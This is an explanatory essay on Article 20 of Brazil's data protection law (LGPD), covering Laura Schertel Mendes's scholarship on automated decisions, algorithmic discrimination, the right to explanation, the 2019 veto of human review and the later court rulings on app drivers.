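# Laura Schertel Mendes on automated decisions and the right to explanation in Brazilian law

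## What does Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law grant, and who is Laura Schertel Mendes?

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Law 13.709 of 2018, the LGPD) gives people rights over automated decisions, which are decisions that software alone makes about them using their personal data, such as turning down a loan, rejecting a job applicant or refusing a public benefit. The person affected can ask for a review of the decision and ask what criteria and procedures produced it. Both requests go to the controller, the company or public body that decides how to use the data. The law has been in force since 2020, and a national authority, the ANPD, enforces it.

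Laura Schertel Mendes was writing about data protection in Brazil before the country had a general law on it. She teaches law at the University of Brasília and at IDP, a law school in the same city, and has a doctorate in private law from the Humboldt University in Berlin. Her 2014 book on privacy, data protection and consumer protection is subtitled "outlines of a new fundamental right". With Danilo Doneda, a lawyer who worked on the drafts of the LGPD, and the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, she edited *Lei geral de proteção de dados (lei n. 13709/2018)* (2020), a collection on putting the law into practice. She also directs IDP's internet law centre, and she and Doneda helped devise the project behind CEDIS-IDP and Jusbrasil's *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (2026), a report on the LGPD in the courts, now in its third edition. Stanford HAI's profile, *Laura Schertel Mendes*, lists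 her as a member of Brazil's National Data Protection and Privacy Council and as rapporteur in 2022 of the Commission of Jurists, the expert body that drafted an AI bill for the Senate.

### The text, part by part

Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) gave the opening sentence of Article 20 its present wording. The sentence entitles a person to request review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and affect the person's interests, expressly including decisions meant to define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Unlike the 2018 text, it does not require a human reviewer.

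The right in Article 20 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Marco Almada, of the European University Institute, and Juliano Maranhão, of the University of São Paulo, argue in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2023) that this excludes decisions a person finally makes using a machine's output. On their reading, it also excludes systems whose output is not a decision, such as the recommenders that pick news for a social network, even though these can affect people in similar ways. They concede that it can be hard to tell in practice whether a human took part. A loan officer who approves whatever the screen shows, for example, is hard to classify. For partly automated decisions, Almada and Maranhão rely on other parts of the LGPD, chiefly the duty in Article 46 to build safeguards into a system from the design stage, and on a broad reading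 of what counts as automated.

The other two conditions are looser. Any legally recognised interest can support a request, at least until the courts or the ANPD narrow the term. The LGPD does not define "profile", but because Article 20 expressly mentions profiling, the right covers the creation of a profile as well as its later use. Almada and Maranhão give the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after looking at an individual credit score. The lending decision falls outside Article 20 because a human made it, but the applicant could still ask for a review of the score.

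Article 18 of the LGPD already grants a right to correct one's data, and "review" adds little to it when the outcome is only a piece of information. It adds more when a system acts. Software that screens CVs estimates how a candidate would perform and then accepts or rejects them. A rejection can be unfair or unlawful, but it is an act and cannot be true or false, so correcting the file does not reverse it. Almada and Maranhão therefore treat the whole decision process as the object of review. The input data may have been wrong, or the model may have been bad even though the data were right. The person may also accept both the data and the model but object to the values that the designers built in. A reviewer can examine all of this and still reach the original result.

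The first paragraph under the opening sentence requires the controller, on request, to give "clear and adequate" information about the criteria and procedures used for the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. Lawyers commonly call this the right to explanation, but the article does not use the word "explanation", and at the start it was debatable whether the right existed. Monteiro (2018) posed that question in the title of *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*. The duty also has a practical gap, because it applies only on request and people seldom request information about a decision they do not know a machine made. Article 18 entitles them to learn whether a controller is processing their data, which is much less than learning that software decided their case.

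Under the second paragraph of Article 20, if a controller withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the automated processing for discriminatory aspects. The audit is at the authority's discretion, so the person cannot compel one, and the paragraph does not require the authority to share its findings with that person. Almada and Maranhão point out that such an audit covers only discrimination. It would not cover a score calculated with equal carelessness for everyone. The 2019 amending law partly eases these limits. It gives the ANPD a general power to audit controllers during enforcement, with due regard for trade secrets, and allows people to petition the authority if they have complained to the controller and got no solution in time.

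Mendes and Doneda published *Reflexões iniciais sobre a nova Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* in a consumer-law journal in 2018. In *A Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, which she wrote alone and published in November 2019, Mendes finds at least three rights in Article 20: to human intervention in automated decision processes, to explanation, and to an audit by the authority where a decision carries a risk of discrimination. The first is weakly supported, because she derives it from the article's opening sentence together with a third paragraph on human review, which she quotes as part of the law although the president had vetoed it four months earlier. The other two are based on text that is in force, though "right" is a strong word for an audit that the authority may decline to carry out.

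Mendes applies the LGPD in three steps. First, a controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty, and must respect principles that include non-discrimination. Second, it must follow procedures, which consist of the person's rights and the controller's duties. Third, sanctions and compensation apply if the controller violates the requirements of either step. Article 20 belongs to the second step, alongside the ordinary rights of access and correction.

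### The credit rules that came first

Before 2018, Brazil regulated personal data sector by sector. Mendes (2019), in *Proteção de dados pessoais*, calls the result a patchwork quilt that protected individuals weakly and left companies unsure of their obligations. The rules for credit came closest to Article 20 and developed in three stages.

Article 43 of the Consumer Code of 1990, as Mendes summarises it, allowed databases on consumers under certain conditions. Consumers could see everything a database held on them, and the entries had to be objective, true and easy to understand. Whoever opened a file had to notify the consumer, errors had to be corrected immediately, and old entries had to be deleted after a set time. The consumer group Idec adds the right to know the sources of the information, in slides for a congressional hearing on changes to the LGPD, *Tratamento de dados no setor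 privado, tratamento automatizado*. All of these rules concern the data that go into an assessment, so a consumer with an accurate file had no right under Article 43 to learn how a lender had weighed it.

The Positive Credit Registry Act of 2011 introduced that claim. The Act regulates databases of people's repayment histories, including both good and missed payments. Idec highlights two provisions, which let consumers learn the main elements and criteria of the risk analysis and request review of a decision made exclusively by automated means. The provision that grants access to the criteria also protects business secrets. Brazilian law therefore had the core of Article 20 seven years before the LGPD, but only for borrowers.

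The third stage was a November 2014 ruling on consumers' claims against credit scoring by the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for federal law below the Constitution. The court held that credit scoring is lawful. It reasoned that a score is a statistical method of assessing risk, not itself a database, so a company needs no consent to calculate one. Companies may keep the formula secret, but they must tell consumers who ask which personal information went into the score and where it came from. The court also held that damages may be due where a company uses excessive or sensitive information, or where wrong or outdated data lead to a refusal of credit.

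Article 20 closely follows this arrangement, under which companies may score people and keep their formulas secret, but people can ask what goes into their scores. The LGPD extended it to public bodies and every sector of the economy, so job applicants and benefit claimants now have rights that only borrowers had before. It also entitled people to information about the procedures used as well as the criteria. The regulator's power to audit was new too. Under the older rules, a company's claim of secrecy could be challenged in court, but there was no data protection authority to investigate it.

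Article 20 lets a person ask for a review of an automated decision, but nothing in it lets them refuse to have a machine make the decision. Idec nevertheless includes a right to oppose automated decisions in its list of Article 20 rights, along with the rights to obtain information, request human review and petition for an audit.

### The European rule

Brazil departed from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on this point, although the LGPD as a whole owes much to the GDPR and Silva and Cruz trace Article 20 to it as well. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract between the parties, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express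 their point of view and contest the outcome.

Almada and Maranhão describe the two provisions as diametrically opposed. They argue that by granting a right to request review of automated decisions, Brazilian law presupposes that controllers may make them. In their view, this implied permission is stronger than the absence of a ban and amounts to a right of the controller, provided that the processing has a legal basis like any other. European courts and regulators have tended to treat Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, although some European scholars read it in a way closer to the Brazilian rule. In practice, a Brazilian company with a legal basis for the data can start using an automated system and wait for review requests, while a European company must first find an exception that applies.

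Mendes calls the LGPD an *ex ante* model of protection, while Almada and Maranhão write that Brazil has only *post hoc* controls on automated decisions. These descriptions are compatible because they refer to different protections. Mendes means the requirement that every use of personal data have a legal basis from the outset, and Almada and Maranhão mean the law's extra protection for automated decisions, which in Brazil applies only after the decision.

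Brazil's Article 20 is more permissive than Article 22 of the GDPR, but it covers more decisions because it sets no threshold for how serious their effects must be. Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a job. European authorities have interpreted this requirement broadly, but it still excludes some decisions.

In December 2023, after Almada and Maranhão wrote their comparison, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which makes the contrast with Brazil clearer. It also held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. This brings European law close to how Almada and Maranhão had already read the Brazilian wording about profiles.

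They warn that, because of these differences, a compliance procedure copied from Europe would include advance restrictions that Brazilian law does not require, and might be unable to handle the number of review requests that Brazilian law permits. They also see a limit in Article 20 because it gives the right to the individual, who must notice a decision and complain about it. A pattern of discrimination across thousands of decisions may not be visible to someone who sees only one of them.

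## What does Mendes say people need to be told about an automated decision, and why?

In their 2019 article on algorithmic discrimination, *Discriminação Algorítmica*, Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo adopt a definition of explanation under which people should be able to learn how the facts about them led to the particular result they received. They argue that people might need this because a classification can be statistically correct and still unfair. A person harmed by such a classification gains little from checking their file, since everything in it may be true.

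Prejudice can enter automated decisions in at least two ways, although automated credit scoring at first looked like a way to overcome it. A programmer who thinks women make poor mechanical engineers may write that belief into the rules. Even if the programmer has no such belief, software that looks for patterns in past data may produce the same result because most of the engineers in the data are men, and the old inequality then appears to be an objective finding.

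### When a sound statistic is unfair

Mendes and Mattiuzzo start from the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer's distinction between sound and unsound generalisations. "People born under Aries are impulsive" is unsound because no evidence supports it. A generalisation can be sound even if it isn't true of most members of the group. Schauer's example is that bulldogs have bad hips. Most bulldogs may have healthy hips, but hip trouble is more common among them than among dogs in general. Much credit scoring uses this kind of comparison. A neighbourhood can have a higher default rate than the rest of the city even though most of its residents repay their loans.

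Schauer thinks people go too far when they call both kinds of generalisation prejudice, and Mendes and Mattiuzzo agree. People tend to do this because they feel that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. But no legal system could do without rules that generalise. The law sets a voting age although some fifteen-year-olds would vote responsibly, and a speed limit although some drivers would be safe above it. A decision is therefore not wrong merely because it treats someone as a member of a group.

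The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow argued in the early 1970s that such decisions can persist without any ill will. People who must decide quickly and with little information use traits they can see, such as sex or education, as stand-ins for traits they cannot see, such as productivity. Their theory addresses only whether this is rational. Mendes and Mattiuzzo draw on Gabriele Britz, a German constitutional lawyer, for the legal question of whether it is fair. Britz points out that risk decisions often use characteristics with no evident connection to the risk, only because they tend to coincide with it. The injustice arises when someone has the stand-in trait but not the trait it stands for.

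They also take a distinction from the economist Andrea Moro. A difference between groups is endogenous if discrimination helps to produce it. Employers who expect women to put family before work hire fewer women, and women with fewer job openings do more of the work at home, which seems to confirm the employers' expectation. A difference is exogenous if the discrimination does not affect it. Young men pay more than young women for car insurance because they have more accidents, and the higher premium does not cause those accidents. The distinction matters economically as well as morally, since an employer who dropped the assumption about women might end up with better staff.

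By this test, using an address in a credit score is questionable. If lenders refuse to lend in a neighbourhood because it is poor, its residents cannot borrow to start businesses or buy homes, which may help keep it poor.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo define algorithmic discrimination to include both unsound generalisations and sound ones that treat a person only as part of a group. Read literally, this definition would include the voting age, which they have just called the kind of rule that law needs. They say only that a sound classification can be unfair "in some cases", and their typology indicates which ones.

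### Four types of algorithmic discrimination

Discrimination by statistical error comes from mistakes by the people who build the system or supply its data, such as collecting data wrongly or writing code that miscounts. For example, a person's record might show a missed payment that belongs to somebody else. Such errors are common in credit. Mendes and Mattiuzzo report that the US Federal Trade Commission put the error rate in American credit reports at between 10% and 21%, depending on the kind of error.

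Discrimination by generalisation can occur even when the data and the model are both correct. Their example is a loan applicant who lives in a poor area but earns more than the neighbours. If the model has only the address, it will put this applicant in the wrong group. Every probabilistic method misplaces some people in this way.

Discrimination through the use of sensitive information harms every member of a group, typical or not. Mendes and Mattiuzzo give the example of a credit score that takes account of religion, which Brazil's credit registry law forbids. To fit their category, a sensitive trait must also be endogenous, or the classification must single out a group with a history of discrimination. The higher car insurance premium for young men meets neither condition, so they doubt that it is discriminatory, although sex may be a sensitive trait. The law bans the use of religion in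 credit scores whether or not either condition is met, so it is stricter here than their category.

The last type, discrimination that limits the exercise of rights, depends on the connection between the information used and a right. German credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who asked to see them, because people who asked frequently seemed statistically more likely to default. Using this correlation, even if it was real, punished people for exercising their legal right of access. Germany responded by amending its data protection act to prohibit using the exercise of these rights against the person exercising them. The Brazilian rights in Article 20 would be open to the same abuse, since borrowers who expected a request to lower their scores would have good reason not to make one.

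The types call for different remedies. Correcting the file fixes a statistical error but does not help the applicant from the poor area, who needs the lender to consider more information about them. Someone whose score fell because of their religion needs the lender to stop using that trait, and more information about them would not help. A person has to know roughly how the decision was made to know which complaint to make.

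The typology is joint work. Mattiuzzo's master's dissertation, *Discriminação Algorítmica* (2019), has the same main title as the article and also proposes a typology of discrimination.

### Explanation and transparency

Two American cases in the article show how secrecy can harm people. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after a commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. His lawyers appealed because the tool's assessment was confidential, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that it did not rest on the score alone. A Brazilian court could give much the same answer, because Article 20 covers only "solely" automated decisions. In the second case, Kyle Behm, who had nearly perfect university entrance exam scores and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, blamed a personality test for his failure to find work. A candidate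 screened out by software may not be able to find out why, or to prove discrimination.

For the meaning of "explanation", Mendes and Mattiuzzo turn to Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. An explanation, on this definition, is a description that people can understand of how a decision-maker took certain inputs and reached a certain conclusion. It gives the reasons for a particular outcome and does not describe the decision process in general. It should answer at least one of three questions:

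- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

An automated decision can be transparent even if the person affected doesn't know every step of the calculation, as long as they can understand how the decision came about. A borrower who received a million lines of code might still have no idea why the bank refused the loan.

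The scholars whom Mendes and Mattiuzzo survey disagree about how much transparency helps. Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron want people to be able to see all the data about themselves, and would ideally open the logic of credit scores to public inspection. They think the threat to human dignity justifies this and see little sign that it would harm innovation. Tal Zarsky sees transparency as only one of several tools for holding officials responsible. Lawrence Lessig, writing about government data, warned that institutions publish much of their information in a form people can't use.

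Joshua Kroll and colleagues go further and give four reasons why transparency is not enough. It is sometimes unattainable, because of national security or because fraudsters would evade a system if they knew how it detects fraud. Published code may be impossible to check if its designers did not build it to be checked. If a system uses chance, as a lottery does, nobody can reproduce its result, even with full disclosure. And a system that learns may have changed by the time anyone inspects it. Kroll and colleagues prefer procedural regularity, where an organisation can show that it applied the same rules to everyone.

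Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, writing about the GDPR, also doubt the value of explanation itself. They fear a "meaningless transparency" like the meaningless consent people already give by clicking on privacy notices. People mostly want a fair result, which information alone does not provide. Edwards and Veale would put the effort into building better systems from the start and giving public agencies the power to supervise them.

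Kroll's four arguments are weaker against explanation, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues define it, than against transparency, because a lender can name the main factor in a refusal without publishing its code. Edwards and Veale's objection is harder to answer, because a borrower can understand the refusal and still not get the loan.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo conclude that transparency and supervision each meet some of the concerns, but that machine learning has made it less certain how well either will work. Whatever mix a country adopts, they want people to have a central role, from choosing design teams and training them in ethics to testing systems before use and reviewing contested decisions. They also cite a more hopeful argument from Cass Sunstein and colleagues, that a well-regulated algorithm can be easier to check for discrimination than a person, because investigators can query it in ways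 that would not produce useful answers from a person.

### An invented loan

In an invented example, a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. Its model can use verified income, but one applicant's income field is empty, so the model uses only the address. It predicts a 14% chance of default, and the lender refuses the applicant. With the applicant's verified income, the prediction would have been 6%.

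Both figures can be right. Suppose 100 people apply from this neighbourhood and 14 would default. Fifty have an income like the applicant's, and three of them would default (6%). Of the other fifty, 11 would default (22%). A lender that looks only at the address assigns everyone a 14% risk and refuses all 100, including the fifty who meet its limit. This is discrimination by generalisation. If the neighbourhood were also a proxy for race, it could be discrimination through sensitive information too.

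Whether the applicant discovers the problem depends on what the lender tells them.

| What the lender provides | What the applicant can learn |
|---|---|
| The prediction of 14% and the limit of 10% | That the prediction was too high, but not why |
| A copy of the data used, showing the correct address | That there is no error to correct; they must guess that the missing income mattered |
| The model's complete code | How the model works, if they can find an expert to read it |
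| The main factor: the address, with no income on file | What went wrong |
| The effect of a change: with verified income, 6% and approval | What went wrong and how to put it right |
| A comparison: a neighbour with the same income, verified, got a loan | That verified income made the difference |

The last three rows correspond to the three questions. The definition requires an answer to only one of them, so a lender can give an answer that is true but doesn't help the applicant get a loan. "You would have got the loan if you lived across town" is a true answer to the question about changing a factor. It tells the applicant that their address counted against them, but not that a payslip would have got them the loan. The definition would protect this applicant only if somebody insisted that the answer name a change the applicant can make.

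If the model had no field for income, the lender could not calculate the 6% by rerunning it. The applicant could still learn that the address determined the outcome, and could object that an address is too little to judge anyone on.

### Does Article 20 require such an explanation?

Mendes and Mattiuzzo do not apply their definition to Article 20. Mendes finds a right to explanation in that article, but its text refers only to "criteria and procedures". Whether her reading is correct depends partly on how much that wording matters.

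European lawyers had already had this argument about the GDPR. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that it contains a right to explanation. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever the law calls it. In Brazil, Monteiro agreed with Selbst and Powles in 2018, a few months after Congress passed the LGPD, and derived the right from Article 20 and two other provisions. One is the law's transparency principle, which guarantees people clear, precise and accessible information. The other is Article 19, which entitles them to a full statement about their data within 15 days, including the criteria used.

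Monteiro's doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação na Lei Geral* (2021), gives due process as a second basis for the right to explanation, since people should be able to understand a decision that affects them well enough to contest it. Monteiro argues that the right exists in Brazilian law and is broader than the European one.

This reading is persuasive, because a right to request review would be of little use to people who didn't know what to object to. But Monteiro defines the right to explanation as a right to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria a controller uses to process data, which is looser than the definition Mendes and Mattiuzzo adopt. The lender in the invented case could say that it estimates default risk from registration data and refuses anyone above 10%. That would describe criteria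 and a procedure without helping the applicant understand the refusal. Article 20 refers to the criteria used "for" the decision, which supports a demand for the main factor in the individual case. It gives less support to a demand for the 6% figure, since the effect of a hypothetical change is neither a criterion nor a procedure.

The courts' earlier rulings on credit help the applicant somewhat. Consumers could already ask which personal information went into a score, and Monteiro argues that the same reasoning should guide the LGPD. In 2016, however, the Superior Court of Justice ruled that people who sue to see the documents behind a score must show that they asked the company first and that they were refused credit because of the score. Monteiro interprets this as a right to explanation for people whom a decision has specifically affected. The requirement is hard to meet, because often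 only the lender knows why it refused.

Trade secrecy is the most direct legal objection, since the transparency principle, Article 19 and Article 20 all make an exception for commercial and industrial secrets. As Monteiro noted in 2018, the law has no test for what counts as one, so someone has to decide case by case. A lender has a plausible claim to keep its formula and weights secret, but a much weaker one to conceal from an applicant that it had no record of their income. The most helpful answers in the invented case would disclose little that a competitor could use, although thousands of answers about hypothetical changes might together reveal a good deal of the model.

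Monteiro also discusses obstacles other than secrecy. Some machine-learning models perform so many operations that even their programmers cannot interpret them. Many people also lack the technical knowledge to follow an explanation, a problem that Monteiro links to Brazil's unequal access to technology. Monteiro therefore proposes fitting the explanation to its recipient and to the risk and opacity of the system, and designing systems to be explainable from the start. An uninterpretable model is less of an obstacle to answering questions about hypothetical changes, because the lender can, for example, enter a different income and run the model again without understanding how it works.

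Mendes and Mattiuzzo kept writing on these subjects. They contributed a chapter in English on credit scoring in Brazil to a 2022 book, and with Mônica Tiemy Fujimoto they wrote one on algorithmic discrimination in the light of the LGPD for *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a treatise that first appeared in 2021. Its second edition (Mendes, Doneda and colleagues, 2023) also includes a chapter on the right to explanation by Carlos Affonso Souza, Christian Perrone and Eduardo Magrani. The chapter's title implies that the right is already enacted in the LGPD, but Franzolin, Monteiro (a different Monteiro) and De Laurentis (2025) were still examining whether the right is viable.

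The breadth of "discrimination" matters when a lender pleads secrecy, because the ANPD may then audit the system only for discriminatory aspects. If generalisation counts as discrimination, as Mendes and Mattiuzzo hold, an auditor could look into the refusal in the invented example. Other readings are narrower. The LGPD's non-discrimination principle forbids processing for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, and a lender that merely failed to ask for a payslip had no such purpose. Monteiro expected auditors to look mainly for sensitive data and for data that go beyond what the stated purpose requires. An auditor looking for these would find only a correct address and might well pass the system.

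## What did the 2019 veto remove, and what is left of the right to review?

The veto removed the guarantee that a person would carry out the review. The version of Article 20 that Congress passed in 2018 let people request review of an automated decision "by a natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. That guarantee never took effect, because the LGPD came into force in September 2020, after the veto. Controllers must still review an automated decision on request, but they can choose whether a person or a machine does it.

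### How the wording changed

Michel Temer first removed the requirement that a person carry out the review. On 28 December 2018, in the last days of his presidency, he issued Provisional Measure 869, which deleted "by a natural person" from Article 20. A provisional measure is a decree that has the force of law but lapses unless Congress turns it into a statute. This one was mainly meant to create the ANPD. Congress had included an authority in the LGPD, but Temer had vetoed that part on the ground that only the executive could propose one. The joint committee that examined the measure noted that software could now carry out the review as well (Congresso Nacional, *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019*, 2019). The government had called the measure urgent because the law had no body to enforce it, but that is no reason to change who reviews a decision.

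Mendes took part in the committee's public hearing on 9 April 2019, according to Congresso Nacional's *3ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019). The other participants included two government officials, a representative of the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, and representatives of the data-marketing and manufacturing industries. Mendes's November 2019 article still treats human review as part of the law, so it is not a comment on the veto.

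The committee's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, a deputy from the Communist Party of Brazil, restored human review in a weaker form. He kept Temer's wording in the opening sentence of Article 20 but added a third paragraph requiring a natural person to carry out the review, under rules the ANPD would write to take account of the organisation's size and nature or the volume of data it processed. The 2018 text had made no such allowance for small firms. Both houses approved the new version unanimously.

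On 8 July 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the third paragraph of Article 20, which provided for review by a natural person, and left the rest of the article as it was. Brazil's constitution allows a president to veto a whole paragraph but not individual words. If the committee had instead put "by a natural person" back into the article's opening sentence, he could not have removed that phrase alone.

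### The government's reasons

Bolsonaro explained the veto to Congress in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). The Ministry of Economy, the Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovation and Communications, the Comptroller-General's office and the Central Bank had asked for it. He argued that opening every automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. He also argued that it would interfere with credit risk analysis, and so affect the volume, price and collateral of bank loans. He expected further effects on inflation and monetary policy, though the message contains no figures.

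Supporters of the veto made their argument more concrete when Congress debated the veto on 2 October (Congresso Nacional, *18ª Sessão Conjunta*, 2019). Vinicius Poit, of the free-market party Novo, described two friends who write a program and gain as many as 100,000 users. He said they could not check every error by hand, and that humans could not review some algorithms at all. Joice Hasselmann, the government's leader in Congress, warned that startups would not set up in Brazil if they had to hire people to review decisions.

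Article 20 provides for a review only when a person asks for one, so the cost depends on how many people ask. Bolsonaro and Poit both wrote or spoke as if somebody would have to review every decision. Suppose, for illustration, that Poit's two friends turn down 100,000 people a year, that 2% of them ask for a review, and that each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 500 hours a year, a little over a quarter of one full-time job. If half of those turned down asked, the reviews would take 12,500 hours, or about seven full-time employees. A bank would hardly notice the smaller workload and could afford the larger one, but the larger one would probably put two friends with a program out of business.

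The third paragraph was meant to address this difference by directing the ANPD to consider a firm's size and data volume. Bolsonaro quoted the paragraph in full but did not discuss that part. JHC, a deputy and former vice-chair of the committee who was himself worried about startups, conceded that large companies already had people who could do the work. It was unclear whether the ANPD could exempt a small firm completely. Under the paragraph's wording, a natural person "must" carry out the review, and the reference to regulation came only after that. Orlando Silva assured Congress that startups would get different treatment, but in 2019 the ANPD existed in law and was not yet operating, so nobody could say what its rules would be.

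The warning about credit is harder to accept. A reviewer can uphold a sound refusal, so human review would change lending only if it were very expensive or if reviewers reversed a large share of refusals. If they did, some of the original refusals may have been mistakes. European lenders that relied on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts or consent already had to offer human intervention. The GDPR had applied for only about a year at the time of the veto, too short to show much about its effect on credit, but the government did not mention the European experience.

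### The case for a human reviewer

Idec had told the committee that either a human being reviews the decision or the algorithms that made the mistake review themselves. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 30 organisations, wrote to party leaders asking them to overturn at least three of Bolsonaro's nine vetoes to the data protection law, including this one. *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*, published by Congresso em Foco in August 2019, sets out the coalition's case. People use automated decisions to determine who gets credit or a job, and the coalition argued that because these decisions can go wrong through the way a system analyses data or the way its designers built it, a review by another machine would be useless to the citizen.

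That conclusion is too broad. In the invented loan case, rerunning the same model on the same data would produce the same 14% predicted risk of default and another refusal. The groups were right that such a rerun is worthless, and Article 20 does not expressly rule it out. But other kinds of automated review can catch some errors. Adding the applicant's income or using a different model, for example, might change the answer without any human taking part.

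A human reviewer can consider objections that the software has no way of receiving. An applicant might object to the use of their address at all, or send an employer's letter that fits none of the form's fields. The reviewer can weigh these if the controller allows departures from the score. A reviewer who only reads the score back to the applicant adds nothing to rerunning the software.

The coalition also cited two foreign examples, the GDPR and New York City. The GDPR does provide for human intervention, but the New York example was weak because the city had only set up a commission in 2017 to examine its public agencies' automated decisions, and had not given people a right to a human reviewer.

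Some of the veto's opponents in Congress played down the cost of human review by understating what it covered. Celso Russomanno, a deputy known for consumer causes, told colleagues that the paragraph concerned only mistyped data, which a startup's owner could correct personally. He said the government had been misled into expecting companies to hire thousands of people. He was right that they would not need thousands, but he reduced review to the right of correction that people already had under Article 18. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, another deputy, kept closer to the paragraph's text. People in the financial sector had complained to him about the cost, and he responded that a person at the institution would have to answer for any proven misuse of data anyway.

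### One vote short

An absolute majority of each house must vote against a veto to overturn it. Congress dealt with the other eight data protection vetoes on 24 September, overturning five, and voted on the human review veto on 2 October.

| House | Votes to keep the veto | Votes to overturn it | Votes needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Deputies | 163 | 261 | 257 |
| Senate | 15 | 40 | 41 |

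The veto survived by one vote in the Senate, although 301 members of Congress voted against it and 178 for it. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a news item from the federal government's data-processing company, reports that deputies and senators kept the veto. Congress did keep it, but the Chamber had voted to overturn it.

Attendance seems to have decided the outcome. The Senate voted after eight in the evening, on a day when it had also voted on pension reform, and many senators had gone back to their offices. Davi Alcolumbre, who was presiding, counted 70 senators present and had staff phone the party leaders to bring senators in, but only 55 voted for or against.

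Opinion among senators moved against the government during the vote. Eduardo Braga, leader of the MDB, first told the party's senators to keep the veto, then reversed the instruction, saying that citizens needed a real person to take responsibility for their complaint. The Democrats' leader, Rodrigo Pacheco, withdrew an instruction to keep it and let the party's senators vote as they liked. Rodrigo Cunha, who had worked on the committee's report with Orlando Silva, asked Alcolumbre to wait for more people to arrive. Alcolumbre promised ten more minutes and later closed the vote with 40 against the veto.

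### What a review has to involve now

Article 20 also doesn't specify how long a review may take or what the reviewer must examine. Some lawyers think the word "review" still carries an expectation of human involvement. In *Revisão de decisões automatizadas na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a doctoral thesis at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, Korkmaz (2022) asks whether the review that the LGPD provides can protect people in substance as well as in form. Korkmaz argues that human intervention is important for a review to have substance, and that controllers should have to account for their reviews against set standards. Korkmaz also argues that the law should protect groups as well as individuals, and should act before something goes wrong. Korkmaz treats explanation as a precondition for review, and wants scrutiny to cover how a system processes data and what it produces,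 as well as its input data.

The constitution could support this reading. Brazil amended it in 2022 to make data protection a fundamental right, and a court could hold that a purely formal review falls short of that right. The history of Article 20 is an obstacle, because a judge who reads "review" as "human review" gives people what Bolsonaro vetoed and Congress failed to restore. But the veto did not forbid human review, and nothing in the remaining text stops a court from ordering it where a machine could not review the decision properly. That narrower position is easier to defend than a general duty of human review.

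Much of the litigation has come from people who work through apps. Transport and delivery platforms collect drivers' locations, routes and ratings, and use this data in decisions that affect drivers' income or access to the app. In the introduction to the 2026 survey by CEDIS-IDP and Jusbrasil, Mendes and Mônica Fujimoto describe the leading case, in which the Superior Court of Justice considered a driver's removal from an app (REsp 2.135.783). The court held that the information behind the removal was personal data, so the LGPD applied, and automated decisions that affect a driver's professional profile must respect transparency and the right to review under Article 20. A platform may suspend a driver without warning if there is a risk to users or the platform, but it must then give the driver its reasons and a chance to answer them, and the driver may seek a review.

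As Mendes and Fujimoto summarise it, the ruling does not say that a natural person must conduct the review. But it makes it hard for a platform to defend a review that only runs the same data through the same software again. If a driver accused of cancelling too many trips replied that the app had crashed, such a review would ignore the reply.

Lower courts have been divided since then. Mendes and Fujimoto report that some judges do not allow a platform to block a driver's account without a defence or human review, and order it to reactivate the account and pay damages. Other judges consider damages only if the driver can prove having asked for a review, even where software did the blocking. Human review therefore survives in some courts despite the veto, but in others drivers can lose because they did not request it in time or did not keep a copy of the request. This is hard on drivers who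 were never told that a machine had made the decision.

The survey's researchers collected more than 24,000 decisions for the latest edition and analysed 5,555 in depth. They looked for rulings that cite specific articles of the LGPD and discuss them seriously. A sample chosen this way is good evidence that judges disagree, but a driver cannot use it to work out the odds of winning an ordinary case.

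### The ANPD's unfinished work

The ANPD could reduce this uncertainty by saying what counts as a review. It asked for public comments on AI and automated decisions in November 2024, and its technical note on the replies (ANPD, 2025) describes regulating Article 20 as a legal obligation of the authority. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), a progress report the ANPD published in August, lists Article 20 under two projects. One would regulate people's rights under the LGPD in general. The other concerns AI and is meant to consider "interpretive parameters" for the right to review. Both projects date back to the agenda for 2023 and 2024. The ANPD has meanwhile taken on enforcement of a new law protecting children online, which led it to add three more topics to its agenda in December 2025.

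ANPD (2025) proposed four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, including people's rights over their data and the use of personal data in AI. Inspectors could therefore judge how a company handles requests for review before ANPD has said what a review must contain.

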